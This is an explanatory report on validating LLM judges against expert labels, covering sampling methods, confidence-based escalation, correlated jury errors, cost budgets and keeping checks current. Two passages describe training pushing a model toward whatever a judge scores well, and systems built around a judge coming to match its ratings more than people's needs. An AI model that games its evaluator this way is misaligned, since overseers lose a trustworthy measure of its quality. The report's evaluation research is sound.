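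A judge that is equally harsh on every system can still rank them correctly, but any score published from its verdicts will be too low. Deciding whether to release a system takes more than a correct average. If a judge accepts three dangerous answers in 1,000 and rejects three safe ones, the average is exactly right, but three patients could still receive dangerous advice.

Training is the hardest test of a judge, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well. A slight preference for a confident tone may hardly affect the scores of ordinary answers, but training can push the model towards that tone until the judge is often wrong. Error rates measured before training are then a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on the trained model's answers.

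### Choosing the answers

A random sample is the best starting point, because the usual tests and corrections depend on it. But experts then spend most of their time on answers that the judge already grades correctly.

If a judge fails on a criterion, experts should grade every answer on that criterion. In the Polish procurement exam, GPT-4o's grades were much closer to the committee's on language than on substance. Karp and colleagues conclude that using LLMs to evaluate legal work is premature without thorough validation and mandatory human checks. An evaluator could use such a judge for language and have lawyers grade the substance. This may save little time, because a lawyer who has read a long judgment for substance needs little extra time to grade its language.

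When the only aim is to estimate how closely a judge agrees with experts, *Metric Match* offers a way to choose a more informative sample:

1. Have the judge and several other LLMs score every answer.
2. Calculate how closely the judge agrees with the other models across the full set.
3. Draw 20 random samples of the size that experts can label, and calculate the same agreement in each.
4. Give experts the sample whose figure is closest to that of the full set, and use the agreement between judge and experts on it as the estimate.

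The method assumes that if the judge agrees unusually well with other models on a sample, its agreement with experts on that sample is also unusual. The researchers tested the method on 15 sets of human ratings, with judges that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, 25 labels chosen this way were as informative as 50 chosen at random. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour for an expert's time, that saves $1,041.67.

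The advantage is less dependable in a single evaluation. *Metric Match* came closer to the true figure than a random sample in only 53.8% of trials, and with 50 labels the two methods were about equally accurate. The method probably helps mainly by avoiding very unrepresentative samples. It estimates only a correlation, so an evaluator who wants to correct an average score still needs a random sample.

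### Sending only uncertain answers to experts

Many evaluators accept the verdicts a judge is confident about and send the rest to an expert. This concentrates expert time on difficult answers, but it leaves the judge's confident errors uncorrected.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and accepts 690, while experts would accept 630. Experts review only the 200 answers that the judge grades with low confidence.

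| | Judge unsure | Judge confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Bad answers accepted | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Good answers rejected | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The experts correct 95 errors but never see the other 65, including 50 bad answers that the judge accepted. Their corrections lower the acceptance rate from 69% to 66.5%, still above the true 63%. Treating the 200 answers they reviewed as a random sample would also give a wrong estimate. The judge's acceptance rate on those answers was 12.5 points too high, so subtracting that from 69% would give 56.5%.

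To fix this, the evaluator can also have experts label a random sample of the confident verdicts. In this example, the experts would find that the judge's acceptance rate on the 800 answers was about 4.4 points too high. Lowering the rate on those 800 answers by that amount brings the overall rate back to 63%.

Confident errors are common. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. When choosing between two answers, Jev was at least 0.9 confident in 12% to 21% of its errors, and GPT-6 in 25% to 41%. On prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident. The researchers set the threshold for escalation using labelled items from the work the judge would grade, because a threshold set on other work might let through many more errors.

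Sending uncertain answers to another LLM saves money but adds little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, when about 50% would be expected if the models' errors were independent. Human raters had also disagreed about most of these items, which may explain part of the overlap.

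On HealthBench, a combination of Jev and Gemini matched Gemini's accuracy at about 16% of the cost. But with thresholds chosen on separate data, no combination that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points in the main tests.

A judge can also look for evidence before referring an answer to an expert. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when it is unsure and flags the answer for human review if it is still unsure afterwards. Experts therefore get fewer questions that a search could have answered. The judge still accepts its confident verdicts without a search.

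### Juries

The judges in a jury often make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be much more accurate than any one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth is:

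effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing judges from different families helped little, because their errors correlated almost as strongly as those of judges from the same family.

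The jury of LLM judges was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an evaluator needs human labels to identify the best judge, so a jury can still reduce the risk of relying on a poor one. Weaker judges did better together on the German law exams, but in Rwanda an equally weighted jury matched clinicians on only one of eleven criteria.

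When the judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. When the judges split, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that an expert should check the answer, but experts who read only disputed answers will miss the errors that all the judges share. The judges were tested on general language tasks on which people often disagreed, so the rates may differ in specialist work.

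### Screening judges without expert labels

Comparing judges with one another can still save expert time by eliminating poor candidates. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. They trained two small models as coaches, and five judges scored the models' replies on seven criteria. The procedure had six stages:

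1. Define the criteria and leave anything that code can check to code.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare the three judges that can run on the institution's own computers with two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.
4. Test whether judges favour their own model family.
5. Check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge.
6. Compare the judges with experts. The team has planned this stage but not yet carried it out.

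In the screening, Granite-4.2-30B gave nearly every reply a top score for relevance, and its scores tracked those of the commercial judges poorly on six criteria, so the team dropped it. Another test used 35 replies that had run to the length limit, most of which ended in repeated or unrelated text. Four judges gave these much lower relevance scores than ordinary replies, but Granite scored them only barely lower. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness than ordinary replies.

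When two judges give opposite verdicts on a factual question, at least one is wrong, but agreement between the remaining judges doesn't show that they are right. This was a particular weakness of the dental study, because Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both the training examples and the reference answers, and no expert checked them. If a reference answer recommended the wrong treatment, all five judges could agree that a reply matching it was correct.

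Even when judges clearly disagree, the evaluator can be unsure which one is right. In 39 of 400 replies, GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag invented information. It may have caught errors that the others missed, or raised false alarms. An expert could review all 39 replies in a little over three hours, at five minutes each, and the team plans to include them in its expert review. The experts will grade without seeing the judges' scores.

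### Working out a budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of a system's answers is acceptable. At the Rwandan study's prices, an expert costs $9.17 per answer and a judge costs $0.12. The judge grades 1,000 answers, and experts label a random 150 of them:

(1,000 × $0.12) + (150 × $9.17) = $1,495.50

If the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts is 0.42, as in the medical assistant example, the combined estimate is as precise as one from this many expert labels:

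150 / (1 − 0.42 × (1 − 150/1,000)) ≈ 233

Those 233 labels would cost about $2,140 without a judge, so the combination saves about $640, or 30%. If the evaluator spent the whole $1,495.50 on experts instead, it would buy only 163 labels. The saving depends heavily on the quality of the judge:

| Squared correlation | Equivalent expert labels | Cost of those labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 181 | $1,660 | $160 |
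| 0.42 | 233 | $2,140 | $640 |
| 0.70 | 370 | $3,400 | $1,900 |

These savings don't include the cost of setting up the judge. Writing the criteria and testing the prompt could easily take more than $640 of expert time, which would make the first evaluation more expensive than using experts alone. The judge becomes worthwhile when the evaluator can reuse the criteria or also needs a provisional verdict on every answer.

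Additional judge scores soon add little. Having the judge grade 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would cost $1,080 more but improve the estimate only as much as about 23 extra expert labels, which would cost about $210.

Some evaluators run the judge several times on each answer because its scores vary. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, recommend more repeats for answers whose scores vary more. Their method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. Repeated calls reduce random variation, but they don't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

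### Keeping the check up to date

A test covers one judge, one set of criteria and the systems whose answers the experts labelled. When any of these changes, the evaluator has to check the judge again, but the expert work required depends on what changed.

| Change | Use of the old expert labels | New expert work |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | Test the new judge on the same answers | Little at first, then some new answers |
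| New or updated system | Only a rough guide, because they describe another system's answers | Label a random sample of the new answers |
| Revised rubric | Still valid for unchanged criteria | Relabel answers on the revised criteria |
| New professional guidance | Still valid where the guidance has not changed | Correct the affected criteria, references and labels |

Testing a new judge on 150 stored, labelled answers costs $18 at $0.12 an answer. If the evaluator also uses those labels to revise the judge's prompt, the test requires newly labelled answers.

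Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* why new systems require new labels. They trained three small judges on answers from older, weaker models to choose between correct and incorrect solutions. On mathematics problems, the judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training. Judges that rely on a prompt alone may lose less accuracy, but evaluators can't assume that they will.

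A more serious problem arises when developers build the judge into the systems it will grade, for example to select training data or choose the best of several draft answers. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a paper about search and question-answering systems, describes a feedback loop. Researchers first confirm that the judge agrees with people. Developers then use it to improve their systems, which increasingly produce answers the judge rates highly. Eventually, the paper argues, the ranking measures how closely systems match the judge's ratings rather than how well they serve people.

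The improvements can be real, since people also prefer some of the results, but the judge's score no longer measures their size. Using a jury or hiding the prompt gives only temporary protection, because developers can also train a system to score well with a jury. The paper recommends collecting new human judgments on the current systems in every round of evaluation. If a developer has used a judge to train a system or select its answers, an evaluator should use a different judge for the final score and still check it against experts.

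### Keeping experts willing and independent

Szymanski and colleagues' ethnographic study of the teaching chatbot shows that experts' willingness also limits what evaluators can ask of them. The teaching experts struggled to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. They also worried that their knowledge would become training data. When the team ran short of examples from experts, it generated more data itself. The experts stayed involved because they trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. An evaluator can make the work easier by asking experts for verdicts and reasons, then using these to draft criteria for them to correct. Evaluators should also tell experts in advance whether anyone will use their labels to train a model.

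Labels for testing a judge should come from experts who have not seen its verdicts. Having experts edit the judge's draft verdicts may save time, but it risks anchoring, in which a person's opinion stays too close to the first one they see. An expert who reads "accurate and complete" before reading an answer may look less carefully for errors, and the resulting label will make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

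A judge can still help find mistakes in expert labels afterwards. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn developed a judge of search results using a few hundred examples labelled by its own specialists. When the judge's label differed from a specialist's, the team checked the judge's reasoning and sometimes found that it relied on a detail deep in a long document that the specialist had missed. Correcting these labels raised the judge's kappa from 0.67 to 0.71, and revisions to the written policy helped raise it to 0.77.

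Part of the increase in agreement between the judge and the experts may come from rechecking only their disagreements. Each time the team changes a label to match the judge, agreement rises, but nobody looks for cases where the judge and the expert made the same mistake. To avoid this, an evaluator can keep the original labels, have experts recheck some agreements too, and report the judge's final result on new answers that experts labelled independently.

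### Work that experts can no longer check

As AI systems improve, they may produce work that even a specialist can't reliably check as a whole, such as a very long proof or an analysis that draws on several fields. An expert's label for such work as a whole is therefore a weak standard to hold an LLM judge to.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that experts rule on specific alleged errors. One model answers a question, and another looks for a mistake and has to point to evidence, such as a counterexample or a faulty step. The two models may then debate the claim before a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, a person decides only whether the alleged error is real, which can be much easier than checking the whole answer.

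The researchers tested the method on mathematics with eight LLMs. The resulting rankings were stable and correlated well with conventional benchmarks. They also remained consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators.

An answer that survives this process may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed an error. Kohli's results show that a unanimous panel can also be wrong, so experts should check some unanimous decisions. The method works only where someone can demonstrate an error from a small part of the work. For example, a lawyer can confirm that a cited article does not exist, and a doctor can confirm that a treatment plan includes a drug the patient is allergic to. These checks do not establish whether the legal argument is persuasive overall or whether another treatment would have been better.
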